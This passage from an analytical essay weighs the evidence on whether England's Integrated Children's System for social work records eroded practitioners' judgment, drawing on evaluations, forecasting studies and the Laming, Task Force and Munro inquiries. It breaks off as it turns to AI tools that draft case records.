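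In one authority, the software required an entry for religion. More than nine in ten referrals had one, but workers had named an actual religion in only about four cases in a thousand. They had recorded a visit in about one referral in a thousand, a figure Bell and colleagues rightly don't believe. In the other authority, the software prevented workers from moving on until they had completed the current item. This worked better, but staff resented it. Even there, care plans usually stated the child's needs, but only 27 per cent recorded what had happened as a result.

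Two experienced practitioners on the team also judged the quality of 153 completed forms from 32 cases. One read all of them and the other read a sample. They rated about a third as good, a third as poor and the rest in between. Short forms such as the initial assessment tended to do best. The researchers had no earlier paper files to compare, and paper files had their own history of problems, so these results show that ICS records were often poor, but not that they were worse than earlier records.

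The designers' own evaluation had a baseline. Hedy Cleaver, Steve Walker and colleagues published the evaluation as a book in 2008, and Randall summarises it. They interviewed staff in four pilot authorities and examined 577 records from 150 case files before the ICS arrived. They then trained more than 700 people to use it and went back to see what had changed. They also interviewed people in health, education, the police and youth justice, whose cooperation the system was supposed to improve.

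Their results were more favourable to the ICS than York's, though not strongly positive. About as many practitioners and managers thought the quality of recording had improved as thought it had got worse. Most professionals saw no effect on work between agencies, but those who did see one usually called it an improvement. The system had made little difference to how well councils monitored the progress of children in care, or to how much those children took part in decisions about their lives.

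The evaluators had helped to design the ICS and had trained the people they were assessing. They also chose authorities that seemed to be "ahead of the game". Both would tend to make the system look better, so the lack of clear gains is more convincing. Bias is less of a concern for the finding that most professionals saw no change in work between agencies, because evaluators hoping for success would have wanted a better result. The evidence runs only to 2005, so it doesn't cover the years when every council had to use the system.

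### Where the 80 per cent came from

In *The Search for Leadership* (2009), William Tate, a management writer who later advised the Munro review, wrote that social workers' computer system "regularly takes up 80% of their day", but he gave no source. A few lines later he quoted Sue White, who said that social workers reported spending between 60 and 80 per cent of their time at a screen. White helped lead the ethnography in five authorities, and its published methods don't include timing how long anyone spent on each activity. The range is therefore social workers' own estimate, and 80 per cent is the top of it.

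Later versions dropped these qualifications. When the Munro review began in 2010, BASW, the British Association of Social Workers, said "surveys" had shown that child protection workers frequently spent more than 60 per cent of their time on computers filling in forms. A 2018 news item on Slough Borough Council's website gave the association's figures as 80 per cent of time on paperwork and 20 per cent with families. Those figures add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no time for travel, phone calls to schools or meetings.

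The measured figures are well below 80 per cent. York's figures for data entry were 15.5 and 27.1 per cent. In the Loughborough study, administration took 49 per cent of the time spent on reviews, the most form-heavy task. But time at a screen is broader than data entry, since it includes reading files, searching for names and answering email. White's team had also concentrated on the teams that handled new referrals, where a worker on duty might well sit at a computer nearly all day. So 80 per cent could accurately describe some people's days, but there is no good evidence that it was true of social workers in general.

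The figure may also predate the software. Holmes and colleagues report that staff consistently estimated that indirect work took 80 to 90 per cent of their time, but the share was often much lower when the same people went through their tasks one by one. The study's first focus groups met in 2001–02, when those authorities still used paper files. The complaint also continued after the ICS. Community Care's *Eileen Munro on the legacy of her child protection review* cites a later survey in which children's social workers estimated that case-related paperwork took 59 per cent of their working time.

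## Did social workers lose skill, or only the chance to use it?

No study of the ICS seems to have tested social workers' unaided judgment both before and after the system arrived, so nobody can say whether they lost skill. The ethnographers started in 2007 and watched people who were already using the software. The York team measured time, opinions and the quality of forms. The designers' own evaluation had a baseline, but it compared case files and interviews, and a social worker can understand a family well without writing much about it in the file.

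Researchers could have tested for a loss of skill by giving a few hundred social workers the same written cases in 2004, with no form and no deadline, and asking what worried them and what they would do next. Repeating the test with the same people in 2009 would have shown whether they had got worse. Comparing people who qualified in 2004 with people who qualified in 2009 would have shown whether newcomers were learning less. Some councils would have had to stay on paper throughout for comparison, because a lot besides the software changed in those five years.

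Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. There is good evidence that social workers had skills they didn't use, suggestive evidence that some skills never developed, and almost no evidence that social workers lost skills they once had.

### Judgment still at work

Many of the workarounds depended on judgment. Teams that quietly kept a case open past the deadline had decided the child's case needed more time. The social workers who refused to sign without the health visitor's information, or to accept a teacher's sighting of the child in place of their own, knew what a sound assessment required. If they had lost the skill, they probably would not have noticed anything was missing.

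Some managers were exercising judgment too. Wastell and colleagues quote a team manager who went back to the concerns in each referral and checked whether the assessment had covered the family's history and picked up any repeated pattern. In 2008 the trade union UNISON reported that many social workers avoided using the ICS when they could get away with it.

Interviews can easily miss lost skill, however, because a worker who can no longer tell a poor assessment from a good one won't know to complain about her own. The complaints show that some workers kept their standards, but not how many.

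The York evaluators denied that workers had lost their autonomy. Their data partly support this, since workers in one authority left most of the initial assessment form empty, which suggests they weren't simply following the software's instructions. But autonomy is different from skill, because a social worker can be free to decide and still decide badly, or be very able and have no say in the decision.

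### From the "social" to the "informational"

Nigel Parton argued in *Changes in the form of knowledge in social work* (2008) that, over thirty years, the profession as a whole had come to deal less with the "social" and more with the "informational". His *Challenges to Practice and Knowledge in Child Welfare Social Work* explains the reasoning in more detail.

On this account, social workers used to build up a picture of how a person had come to be where she was, who mattered to her, and why she behaved as she did. From the mid-1970s, a series of inquiries into child abuse scandals put pressure on that way of working. In response, social workers were expected to collect, share and store more information, and to follow more detailed procedures. Parton draws on David Howe, who argued in the 1990s that social workers had become more concerned with what clients did than with why they did it.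 Knowing what clients did may be enough if the purpose is to sort families by risk and allocate resources.

Computers then gave this habit a structure. Parton borrows the media theorist Lev Manovich's contrast between narrative and database. A narrative has a beginning, a middle and an end, with one event leading to another, while a database is a collection of items that users can search and rearrange, with no story connecting them. A social worker filling in a database must break what she knows into items that fit its fields, and whatever doesn't fit tends to get lost. Parton also distinguishes knowledge, which usually involves somebody who knows and understands, from information, which people can store and pass on without understanding it.

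Parton's theory is based on other people's research rather than new observations of social workers. It describes the records well, since both the ethnographers and the York team's respondents found them fragmented. It has less support as a description of how social workers thought, because a social worker can record a case in fragments and still understand it as a story. The student in the disabled children's team, for example, reasoned about causes and even got his explanation into the record.

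If she does, the story is of little use to the next worker, and a trainee who learns mainly from records may never see how an experienced colleague put it together. So Parton's argument, if it is right, is mostly about skill that one generation didn't use and the next perhaps never developed, and it doesn't require anyone to have lost an ability.

It also makes the ICS less important. Parton says the changes began long before the new IT systems, and he rejects the idea that technology alone determines social change. In his view, computers had mainly entrenched an existing managerial culture, and could in principle have been used to unsettle it. He cites a 2005 survey of 2,200 social care professionals, taken before councils had to use the ICS. More than half said they spent over 60 per cent of their time on administration, and 95 per cent thought social work had become more bureaucratic and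 less focused on clients over the previous five years.

### What newcomers learned

The best ICS evidence on whether workers failed to develop skill comes from ethnographers, who observed that habits of working fast were becoming normal, especially among newer staff. In some teams, managers worked closely with new recruits and taught them local methods for getting the best out of the ICS. In one particularly pressured team, managers complained that workers spent too long "social chatting" or needed lessons in "diary management". A recruit on that team could easily have concluded that talking to people was poor time management.

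But a newcomer who works fast because everybody around her does may still be able to work slowly and well. To find out, somebody would have had to give her time and see how she used it. The researchers didn't follow new staff over several years or compare them with people who had started on paper.

*Improving the accuracy of social work judgements* (Wilkins, 2024) notes that social workers rarely get feedback on the quality of their judgments, citing the Department for Education's front-door study, *Clinical Judgement and Decision-Making in Children's Social Work* (Kirkman and Melrose, 2014). A social worker who wrongly closes a case may never hear about it, and if the family comes back, the new referral may go to somebody else. The lack of feedback would hold back learning in an office that used paper too.

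Philip Gillingham studied the growth of expertise more directly, through ethnographic research in the Department of Child Safety in Queensland, Australia. He looked at how practitioners used four Structured Decision Making tools, designed by an American research centre, when they took in and investigated cases. Practitioners didn't use the tools as the designers had intended, and the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. The subtitle of *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), a paper from this research, includes the worry that agencies were "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes".

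These tools went further than the ICS because they were meant to structure the decision as well as the record of it, but they didn't always displace judgment. Wilkins cites Gillingham and his colleague Humphreys as reporting that practitioners might adjust what they entered so that the tool gave the answer they had already reached. Practitioners who do this are still making up their own minds. A beginner with no view of her own can't do it, so the same tool could leave an experienced worker's skill intact and stop a newcomer from acquiring any.

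The mechanism is plausible, but it was hard to isolate in Queensland. Gillingham later recalled that qualified social workers were "few and far between" there when he did the fieldwork in 2007, and that he saw some practice bad enough to count as gross incompetence. The department relied on in-house training and decision tools to make up for the missing education. Workers who had never studied social work might have lacked expertise with or without the tools. Gillingham could observe how they used the tools, but he couldn't learn from ethnography how skilled they would have become without them.

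Queensland has since moved to abolish the tools for a different reason. 2SER's *Structured Decision Management needs to be abolished* (2024) reported that they had been found to disadvantage Indigenous families.

### A simulated office

Some of the ICS ethnographers did build a simulation that could have tested the effect of software on judgment. *Social work in the laboratory* (Wastell, Peckover and colleagues, 2011) describes BRIGIT, which simulates the electronic recording systems in children's services. It is a microworld, a type of experiment in which people work through a made-up but realistic situation while researchers change one condition at a time. A researcher could, for example, vary the time pressure and watch how social workers handled the same information.

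In a real office, the busy team and the quiet team work with different families and have different managers and histories, so a difference in their decisions could have many causes. Ethnographers can't avoid this problem, but a simulation solves it by giving every social worker the same family.

Wastell and colleagues called their experiment preliminary. They concluded that social workers found the BRIGIT simulation psychologically convincing, and that it was useful for exploring the culture of practice and the different ways professionals made sense of a case. These conclusions are about BRIGIT as a research tool, not about whether years of using the ICS had changed anybody's judgment. A short experiment with the deadline switched on and off would be good at detecting unused skill, because a worker who improves as soon as she has more time must already have had the skill. Detecting lost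 skill would require a baseline or a comparison group.

### Scoring social workers' forecasts

The closest thing to a measurement of unaided judgment came nearly a decade after the ICS stopped being compulsory in England. In *Good Judgement and Social Work Decision-Making*, Wilkins, Foster and colleagues (2020) asked 283 social workers and social work students in England to read four short case studies based on real referrals. After each one, participants answered four questions about what had happened next, such as whether the council took no further action or the child came into care within 12 weeks, by giving each outcome a probability from 0 to 100 per cent.

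The researchers marked the answers with the Brier score, which penalises a forecast according to how far it was from the truth. If *x* is the probability a person gave to what actually happened, and *y* the probability she gave to its not happening, her score is

(1 − *x*)² + (0 − *y*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a social worker thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that a child will be referred again. She scores 0.125 if that happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. Somebody who answered "50 per cent" to every question would score 0.5, which the researchers used as the benchmark for chance.

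The average score was 0.47, where lower is better. Of the 283 participants, 177 did better than chance and 106 did not. Neither years since qualifying nor current role made a significant difference, although the sample ranged from students to people with long careers. Participants aged 25 to 34 did best, with an average of 0.44, but age alone explained only about 2 per cent of the variation and wasn't significant once the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

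The score of 0.47 can't show whether years of box-ticking reduced social workers' skill, because there is no earlier score to compare it with. Social workers in 1995 might have scored 0.47 as well. Wilkins's review of earlier research includes a 2008 study in which Forrester followed 400 referrals and judged social workers' accuracy in identifying the risk of serious abuse to be "comparatively high". That result isn't directly comparable with 0.47, because Forrester looked at whether closed cases came back because of suspected maltreatment, which is a different and probably easier test than estimating the probability of each of 16 events. Two American studies in the same review both examined decisions about whether maltreatment had occurred, yet one put accuracy at 42 per cent and the other at between roughly 74 and 87 per cent. When methods vary this much, a difference between two studies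 is very weak evidence of a change in skill.

If, as in this test, qualified workers with long careers forecast no better than beginners, then practice doesn't seem to build this ability, so software can hardly have eroded it. Perhaps the ability doesn't develop because nobody tells social workers how their cases turned out. Or the test may have missed what experienced workers are good at, such as getting a frightened child to talk and noticing what a parent avoids saying.

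The test may have been harsh. The researchers chose equal numbers of referrals for each of four outcomes, so a quarter of the 12 cases ended with the child in care. Real referrals end that way far less often, and a social worker who knew how rare this is would have lost marks for it. Participants also had to forecast what one unnamed council had done, so somebody who correctly saw that a child needed help would score badly if that council had closed the case. Wilkins and colleagues play down this second problem, arguing that a good forecaster would allow for not knowing the council. That is fair if the test is meant to measure forecasting, but less so if it is meant to show whether somebody is a good social worker.

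Wilkins and Meindl (2022), in *Can Child Protection Social Workers Forecast Future Actions, Events and Outcomes?*, followed two social workers in inner London for eight months as they made 249 forecasts about five families they knew from their own caseloads. The worker who qualified in 2016 scored 0.44, where lower is better, and the one who qualified in 2020 scored 0.53, slightly worse than chance. Experience may explain the difference, but the more experienced worker also had the two families that were easiest to forecast. In both cases, the decision to remove the children permanently had already been made, so less remained uncertain. Neither worker had qualified when the ICS was compulsory in England.

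Wilkins and Meindl also point out that social workers' forecasts are harder to judge than weather forecasts, because a social worker who expects violence will try to prevent it, and if she succeeds her forecast looks wrong. They left out the question that matters most, whether the child would suffer significant harm, because there is no objective way to score it.

There are signs that forecasting is a real skill that some social workers have. When 63 of the original participants took a second survey, some of those who had done well the first time did well again. It is less clear whether training can improve the skill. In the 2020 trial, participants did one of three short online exercises or read general material, and none of the exercises produced a significant improvement. Cardiff University's *New research shows the potential for improving social work decision-making* nevertheless credited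 one exercise, on avoiding bias, with lifting participants from the equivalent of 25th out of 100 to 10th. In the trial report, that group scored only 0.02 better than the comparison group after adjustment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 2024 study used fuller training, but Wilkins makes no claim about whether it worked. On one case, 33 people averaged 0.65 in the initial survey, and a group of ten got a better score, 0.30, after training. Wilkins had picked high scorers on tests of reasoning and open-mindedness for the training, however, some of whom had seen the case before, and the 0.30 came from pooling their answers. Pooling helps even if nobody has learned anything. If two people put the chance of an event at 20 and 80 per cent and it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.68, but their pooled forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5. The study shows that a council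 could measure its staff's judgment with a survey and a few old cases. If a council had done so in 2004, there would now be earlier results to compare with.

### Other things that changed

Even a measured decline would not have settled what caused it, because the ICS arrived alongside several other pressures on social workers.

The number of referrals also put pressure on social workers. Wastell and colleagues put the average for an English social services department at 306 a month in 2006/07, and the national total was rising by the end of the decade. Having too many cases mainly prevents people from using their skill, so the skill should reappear if the caseload falls. The safer practice in the ethnography's quieter teams fits this. But if the caseload stays high for years, newcomers will get little practice at doing the job properly, and the result will look much like the effect attributed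 to the ICS.

The effects of targets and inspection are even harder to separate from those of the software, because the deadlines came before it, and White and colleagues explain that the standard initial assessment record did too. If a social worker learned to stop enquiring on day seven, the cause may have been the target rather than the software.

Staff turnover could lower a team's skill without anyone in it getting worse. Wastell and colleagues describe a widespread problem in recruiting and keeping experienced staff, which was already on record in 2002, before the ICS was in general use. If four newly qualified people replace four experienced workers in a team of ten, the team's average judgment will probably fall, even if nobody's own judgment has declined. A researcher who tested the team before and after would have to track individuals to tell whether the fall came from turnover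 or from people losing skill. The software may have driven some people out, in which case it contributed to the fall without eroding their skill.

Turnover also leaves newcomers with fewer people to learn from. Whittaker, Moser and colleagues (2021) designed a randomised trial in response to the resulting inexperience. Novice social workers worked through complex scenarios in a computer lab and received recorded feedback from an expert panel. The trial tested whether their decisions became more like those of experienced practitioners. This is a useful way to study skill that has not yet developed, as long as the experienced practitioners' decisions are sound.

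Social workers also had every reason to fear being blamed for missing something after the outcry over Baby P. The 17-month-old boy, known at the time by that name, died in August 2007 in Haringey, the London borough criticised over Victoria Climbié's death. The trial of his mother, her boyfriend and another man ended in November 2008, and the press coverage caused an outcry about the failings of the borough's child protection services. But the case can't have started the problems with the ICS, because the York team had found largely empty forms and unhappy staff in the pilot authorities by 2006. The ethnographers' fieldwork began before the outcry and continued after it, and they report their observations from both periods together, so it's hard to tell how much the outcry changed what they saw.

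The prospect of blame may also change judgment in a way that looks like a loss of skill. *Experience Effects on Risk Assessments*, an exploratory study, compared how student social workers and practitioners rated the risk to children in written cases. Students were generally more swayed by their emotional reactions to a case, but the prospect of blame affected practitioners more. The researchers couldn't know the true risk to the children, so they couldn't say which group judged better. A practitioner who has learned to consider how a decision will look at an inquiry may rate a case differently than she would have as a student, even if her ability to assess the family hasn't changed.

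## What did the official inquiries conclude, and what followed?

Three official inquiries in England criticised the ICS between March 2009 and May 2011. They relied mostly on what social workers and managers told them, and none tested anybody's judgment, so they couldn't settle whether social workers had lost skill. They persuaded ministers to loosen the system. One of them, Eileen Munro's, also described how a service could lose skill even if no individual social worker got worse.

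### Laming's progress report

After the Baby P case, the government asked Lord Laming, who had led the Climbié inquiry, to report on progress in child protection. In March 2009 he reported complaints from many contributors that an "over-complicated, lengthy and tick-box assessment and recording system" was compromising their judgment. Munro later quoted this complaint.

Contributors told him that some systems made them enter the same details again for each child in a family. Most systems couldn't produce a chronology that social workers could use in court, although the government's June 2008 specification required one. The printouts were hard to use with families, and the software did little to help anyone think through risk.

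But practitioners and managers did not want to go back to paper. Laming described one authority where the ICS was working fairly well. The authority's managers had an open relationship with the supplier, its IT team understood children's services, and its leaders kept reminding staff that the quality of an assessment mattered as well as the deadline.

Laming therefore treated the trouble largely as a matter of uneven local software. He asked the department to study whether to roll out a single national system or find another way to lead the councils and their suppliers more firmly. He also wanted every referral from another professional to lead to an initial assessment. Somebody from the council would then have met the child each time, but social workers would have had to fill in many more of the forms that his contributors were complaining about. Munro's figures for England show that initial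 assessments were already increasing, from 349,000 in 2008/09 to 390,600 the year after, when referrals rose steeply following the publicity about Baby P.

### The Social Work Task Force

The Social Work Task Force (2009), which ministers had appointed to advise on reforming the whole profession, saw the problem differently. Ministers asked it in March to review the ICS, and it reported on 5 May. A sub-group met front-line staff and the ten software suppliers, read council documents, and surveyed more than 500 users online.

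The Task Force described the balance of opinion without giving percentages, and people angry about the software probably had more reason to fill in the survey, but the pattern of answers is still informative. The great majority of front-line social workers felt that the ICS did not support them well, and they complained most about the exemplars and forms. Many managers found it helpful for monitoring compliance and performance indicators, though those closest to the front line tended to agree with the social workers. Both groups may have been right, since software can help a manager count assessments while hindering the person who does them. Practitioners also told the Task Force that the timing of the indicators could encourage hasty and risky decisions, which the ethnographers had seen in the busiest teams.

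The Task Force found that people were treating three kinds of problem as one. Some problems were local, such as slow hardware, poor planning or weak support from a supplier. Others came from the decision to let each council specify and buy its own product, which had multiplied the local variation. And some came from the government's ambitions, because it had used the forms to impose a model of practice that many social workers didn't find helpful. The Task Force wrote that, whatever the model of practice, "an IT system is not the right way to ...".

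A single national product might have reduced the local variation, but it could easily have further entrenched the unwanted model of practice. The Task Force advised against even studying the idea because councils and suppliers would stop planning and improving their existing systems while they waited for a decision. It also rejected calls to scrap the ICS, since councils would have had to find another electronic record straight away.

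Instead it asked the department to let councils and suppliers revise or remove the forms and exemplars, and to drop the October 2009 deadline for phase 1C, the next stage of the system. It wanted a named senior manager in each council to take charge of improvements. In the longer term, it wanted the department to review the aims of the whole system and judge it first by whether it supported good front-line practice.

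The department quickly agreed to relax both the forms and the deadline, according to Digital Health's *Task force demands ICS overhaul* (2009). *Children's minister sets out ICS improvements for councils* (Mahadevan, 2009) reported that the children's minister, Delyth Morgan, told councils in June that they no longer had to meet every national specification. This mattered financially because councils had previously needed to comply with the national requirements to get capital funding for their systems. Now, Community Care reported, they could use "local discretion", and those that had missed the phase 1C deadline could still apply for a share of a further £6.4 million.

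Morgan also said the Task Force had agreed that the ICS was "the right system". This was a generous interpretation, because the Task Force had asked for a fundamental review of the system's purpose.

The Social Work Task Force's final report, *Building a safe, confident future* (November 2009), dealt mostly with training, supervision, working conditions and careers, but the Task Force also asked the government to make sure that performance indicators stopped favouring completed processes over the quality of the service. Ministers accepted all 15 recommendations.

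In the spring, many people had told the Task Force that new social workers could lack the practical, analytical and report-writing skills they needed. They blamed the selection of students, the content of university courses and a shortage of good placements. Some also described newly qualified staff in jobs so difficult that no initial training could have prepared them. So the official evidence that newcomers lacked skill pointed mainly to causes that predated their use of an ICS. The Task Force proposed a supported and assessed first year in employment, which would help whether the cause was the university course or the software.

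### What Munro found

In June 2010 the new coalition government asked Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection in England. She published three reports between October 2010 and May 2011. Her evidence included more than 450 submissions, visits to ten local authorities, meetings with 250 children and young people, and a survey with about 550 responses.

Munro found in October 2010 that most of the systems in use still followed the old requirements, despite the relaxation. Some suppliers could relax the workflow and simplify the forms fairly easily, but others had built inflexible products, and some councils faced significant costs if they wanted changes. Councils also still had to collect data for central government. Social workers might therefore keep filling in forms that central government no longer required.

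Practitioners told Munro's team that the forms were repetitive and gave them little help in analysing a case. The workflow controls had also created repetitive data entry that hadn't existed before the ICS and that nobody could bypass. Munro concluded that new tools always change a task to some extent, though people tend to think of them as easier ways to do the same task, and that designers had paid too little attention to these changes.

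By May 2011 Munro had settled on three principles for replacing the software. A system should preserve the story of a family and of everyone's dealings with it. Councils should be able to change the system easily. Its designers should start from what front-line workers need, and normally put those needs ahead of the demand for management information when the two conflict.

She didn't want to abolish rules. She warned in her first report that "there was no golden age", since each earlier reform had responded to serious defects in practice. She thought simple procedures were valuable when people from several agencies, who might never have met, had to work together on a case.

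Her final report concluded that most of the bureaucracy that held practitioners back started and continued at local level, not in central government. One council, for example, had stopped all its employees from claiming for taxis, so social workers had to take extremely distressed children on public transport. She also cited a study by Elaine Farmer and colleagues, in which the success rate for returning children to their birth families ranged from 10 to 64 per cent, mainly because of differences in the skill and effort of the social work team. The teams worked under the same national rules, so those rules left a good deal of room for skill to affect the results.

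### How a service can lose skill when no individual does

Munro and her colleague David Lane drew a causal loop diagram for the first report, and it is the inquiries' most interesting contribution to the question of skill. Each arrow means that a change in one thing raises or lowers another.

The loop begins with people in charge who believe that detailed procedures work, so they expect more procedure and enforce it. Enforcement leaves social workers less scope to use their own judgment on the variety of families they meet. With less scope to do anything else, social workers comply more, and the people in charge can ease off until compliance slips again. Munro compares this kind of loop to a thermostat, which keeps bringing the temperature back to the level someone has set.

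Narrower scope also unintentionally makes social workers less satisfied with the job, so more of them leave. As turnover rises, the average experience of the staff falls, and the public standing of child protection workers eventually falls too.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the step from turnover to experience could be. Suppose a service replaces a share *q* of its social workers each year with newly qualified people, and everyone is equally likely to leave. If the average experience is *A* years, then a year later those who stayed have *A* + 1 years on average and the new arrivals have none, so the new average is

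(1 − *q*)(*A* + 1)

The average stops changing when this equals *A*, which happens at *A* = (1 − *q*)/*q*. The average settles at 9 years with 10 per cent turnover and at 4 years with 20 per cent.

Laming put turnover among children's social workers at 9.6 per cent in 2006, close to the lower of these rates. But in some of the authorities he visited, more than half the social workers were newly qualified, with less than a year's experience. Those authorities could have lost most of their experience through staff leaving, even if no individual social worker had forgotten anything.

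A service that loses skill because experienced people leave needs a different remedy from one whose staff lose skill through lack of practice. Refresher training can't replace the people who left, though better jobs might persuade the next group to stay. The skill may also still exist elsewhere. Munro observed in 2011 that many of the best practitioners moved to the voluntary sector, where they could spend more time with families, or into management, because local authorities offered so few promotions to people who stayed in practice. That career structure would have moved experienced people away from the front line with or without the ICS.

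The diagram has no arrow from the average experience of staff to the quality of help that children receive. Munro links quality to scope instead, using the same argument from Ashby's law that the ethnographers had used against standardisation. A test of social workers' forecasts by Wilkins and colleagues a decade later gives a reason to hesitate before adding the missing arrow, because people with long careers did no better than beginners. So a workforce that loses years of experience doesn't necessarily lose the same amount of every skill.

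### "We just followed the rules"

The diagram's other main path shows why people might not notice the damage. Munro uses a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, people check whether they are meeting a target and correct themselves if they aren't. In double-loop learning, they also ask whether the target is the right one. A thermostat can only do the first. In single-loop learning, a social work team asks whether staff finished the form within ten days. In double-loop learning, the team also asks whether meeting that deadline is a good measure of having helped this child.

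Munro argues that compliance can stop mistakes from prompting the second kind of question. If less scope leads to worse help, and worse help leads to errors, people should doubt the procedures and eventually relax them. But suppose a child is badly hurt after a team has closed her case. The file shows that the team logged the referral within a day, finished the assessment on time and filled in the required boxes, so the council can truthfully say that its staff followed the procedures. Once everyone accepts that answer, nobody has much reason to ask whether the deadline led the social worker to close the case before the health visitor rang back.

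The defence also becomes more useful as procedures multiply, because there is more compliance to point to. Munro describes a vicious circle in which the child protection sector becomes "addicted to prescription".

Some of Munro's other evidence fits this. Official reviews of cases in which children had died or suffered serious harm had been repeating the same lessons for two decades. Even when reviewers concluded that gaps in knowledge and skill were central to what went wrong, they tended to recommend more compliance with more procedures. The main government guidance on child protection had grown from seven pages in 1974 to 390 in 2010. But guidance can grow for ordinary reasons, and Munro says this guidance grew mainly because officials kept adding advice on good practice.

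The history of the ICS is partly a counterexample. Within about three months of Laming's report, ministers relaxed a system their own department had designed. However, they acted because social workers complained, not because of a count of mistakes. That is consistent with Munro's suspicion that organisations had trouble seeing their errors, but it also shows that a service can reconsider its targets if enough of its staff object loudly.

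### How much the diagram can support

In 2010 Munro and Lane presented the diagram as an illustration of systems thinking. They wrote that they were not offering "definitive conclusions", called their account of child protection hypothetical, and explained that the arrows do not show the size of an effect. The drawing would be the same whether procedures had a tiny effect on job satisfaction or a very large one.

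Munro's final report, in May 2011, had little of the earlier caution. It included a new diagram that named the ICS and illustrated some of what she called the "unintended consequences" of the growth of rules. In the diagram, dissatisfied social workers take more sick leave or resign, and those who remain take on more cases. They have less time for each family, their relationships with families suffer, children do worse, and the job becomes even less satisfying. It also shows time spent on the ICS worsening this cycle by taking more hours away from families. Munro had gathered a lot of testimony since the first diagram, but the appendix has no measurements of how strong these links were.

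Some of the links have support elsewhere in Munro's report. She cites research on staff turnover which suggests that social workers are more likely to stay if they have good support and more direct work with families. Early findings from Northern Ireland suggested the same, though she calls that evidence anecdotal in a footnote.

Her most striking example is the London borough of Hackney, where small teams shared each case and a coordinator did all the data entry. Staff sickness fell by 55 per cent, and the share of temporary agency staff fell from 50 to 7 per cent. Both changes fit the diagram. But Hackney changed seven aspects of its service at once, including whom it recruited and how it trained them, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from having fewer rules and less typing. Munro's own university also helped produce the evaluation.

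The diagram also leaves out some obvious rival explanations. Social workers told the Task Force that constant media attacks were making it hard to do the job and to recruit people. A social worker who resigned in 2009 might have been fed up with the forms, frightened by the newspapers, or both.

### Shared people and shared evidence

Three critical inquiries in a little over two years support the ethnographers' findings, but less strongly than three independent inquiries would, because some of the same people and much of the same evidence appear in more than one of them.

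Sue White, who helped lead the ethnography, sat on the Task Force and then on Munro's reference group. She and David Wastell were in the group of six that advised Munro on information technology, as was Jackie Rafferty, who co-wrote the York team's evaluation. When Munro reported that the forms disrupted social workers' ability to tell a family's story, she cited papers by the ethnographers and the York team. She also reused evidence submitted to Laming and to the Task Force.

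This was not improper. White, Wastell and Rafferty knew more about the ICS than almost anybody, and an inquiry that ignored them would have been worse. But if White's team had misread what it saw in five local authorities, White's presence on an advisory group would not have exposed the mistake.

The inquiries added some evidence of their own. The Task Force surveyed hundreds of users whom the ethnographers had not met, and Munro's team visited councils and watched them trying to change their software. This evidence makes it very likely that dissatisfaction was widespread and that the forms were a large part of the reason. It gives much less support to the claim that the ICS made children less safe, because the inquiries didn't follow up the quickly closed cases either.

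### Deadlines and caseloads

Munro recommended that the government remove the distinction between initial and core assessments, along with the timescales for both. The best argument for keeping the timescales was the worry that had led to them, which was that cases would drift. Without a deadline, a busy team may leave a child whose situation is worrying but not dramatic waiting for months. Managers who told the Task Force that the ICS helped them monitor compliance were dealing with a real problem, and a deadline gave them something simple to check.

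Munro wanted councils to pay attention to timeliness throughout their work with a child, and she warned that drift and delay could seriously harm children's development. Her draft list of national data included the average number of working days that a council took to decide whether a child was in need and to offer help. The list set no target for this figure, so managers could see a service slowing down without staff having a reason to rush an assessment on the last day before a deadline.

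However, an average is a weak safeguard for the individual child. If a team takes 10 days over each of nine children and 110 days over the tenth, its average is only 20 days, and someone would still have to check individual cases to find the delay. A fixed deadline at least flags the tenth child's case, although a team can meet it by marking an unfinished assessment as complete.

Another objection is that the reforms did too little about caseloads. Laming had asked for national guidelines on maximum caseloads for social workers, weighted by the complexity of the cases. The Task Force agreed that caseloads had to be manageable but worried that managing them could create more bureaucracy. In its final report, it asked employers to publish information on whatever ceilings or controls they used. Community Care reported that the new national standards for employers would not include numerical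 limits.

Munro's first diagram doesn't mention caseloads. Her second shows them rising only when colleagues fall ill or resign. It has no arrow for the number of families coming in, even though her first report said that the high rate of referrals was seriously affecting every other part of social work. This is a serious gap, because the quieter teams the ethnographers studied relied much less on short-cuts under the same deadlines. If a council's figures matched the national ones, it had 11 per cent more children referred to it in 2009/10, and it could have scrapped every form and still had too few people to visit them.

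### After the rules changed

Some councils were allowed to work without fixed deadlines before Munro had finished her review. In February 2011, *The Munro Review of Child Protection Interim Report* named five that had asked to try it: Cumbria, Gateshead, Hackney, Knowsley and Westminster. Ministers were to suspend certain requirements for six months if the councils accepted their conditions. By May, all but Gateshead had exemptions. Munro reported that social workers and managers in Westminster and Knowsley were using the extra flexibility to balance speed against accuracy, and that the trials showed how councils could use greater freedom responsibly.

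She wrote at most about three months after ministers began granting the exemptions. The councils had also volunteered, and Hackney had reorganised its whole service before the trial began. So when she recommended ending the deadlines everywhere, she had reason to think that keen, well-led councils could manage without them for a short time. She couldn't yet know whether their assessments were better, or what would happen in a struggling council that hadn't asked for an exemption.

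Munro warned ministers against choosing only the reforms they liked, because removing rules without helping staff to learn and improve would not produce better practice. But she also thought it would be a mistake to wait for councils to prove they could be trusted, because they could not do so while the rules were still in force. In her 2012 progress report, she judged that reform was heading in the right direction but needed to move faster.

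The government made a partial change in 2013, dropping the separate initial assessment but keeping the 45-day limit. A social worker could now wait a week for a health visitor to ring back without missing an early target, as long as she finished the assessment within 45 days. This was a substantial change for people who thought the split between two assessments was the main problem, but a compromise for those who objected to national deadlines in principle.

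The complaint about time continued after England stopped requiring councils to use the ICS in 2010. In 2022 Josh MacAlister's independent review of children's social care reported that social workers who worked directly with families spent less than a third of their time with them. This figure can't be compared directly with the York or Loughborough figures, which covered particular tasks rather than the whole working week. Still, the national specification was probably never the only thing keeping social workers at their desks.

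## What happens when AI writes the case record?

Josh MacAlister was children's minister by November 2026, when the government had just issued guidance on using AI in social care in England. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), he argued that AI could remove some administration and free social workers to use their skills "where they matter most".

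Many councils have already bought tools that record a social worker's conversation with a family and draft the case record from it. Under the ICS she wrote the record herself, but with these tools she checks a draft instead. This may save many of the hours she spent writing records, but it may also remove a part of the job in which she worked out what she thought.

### From a conversation to a record

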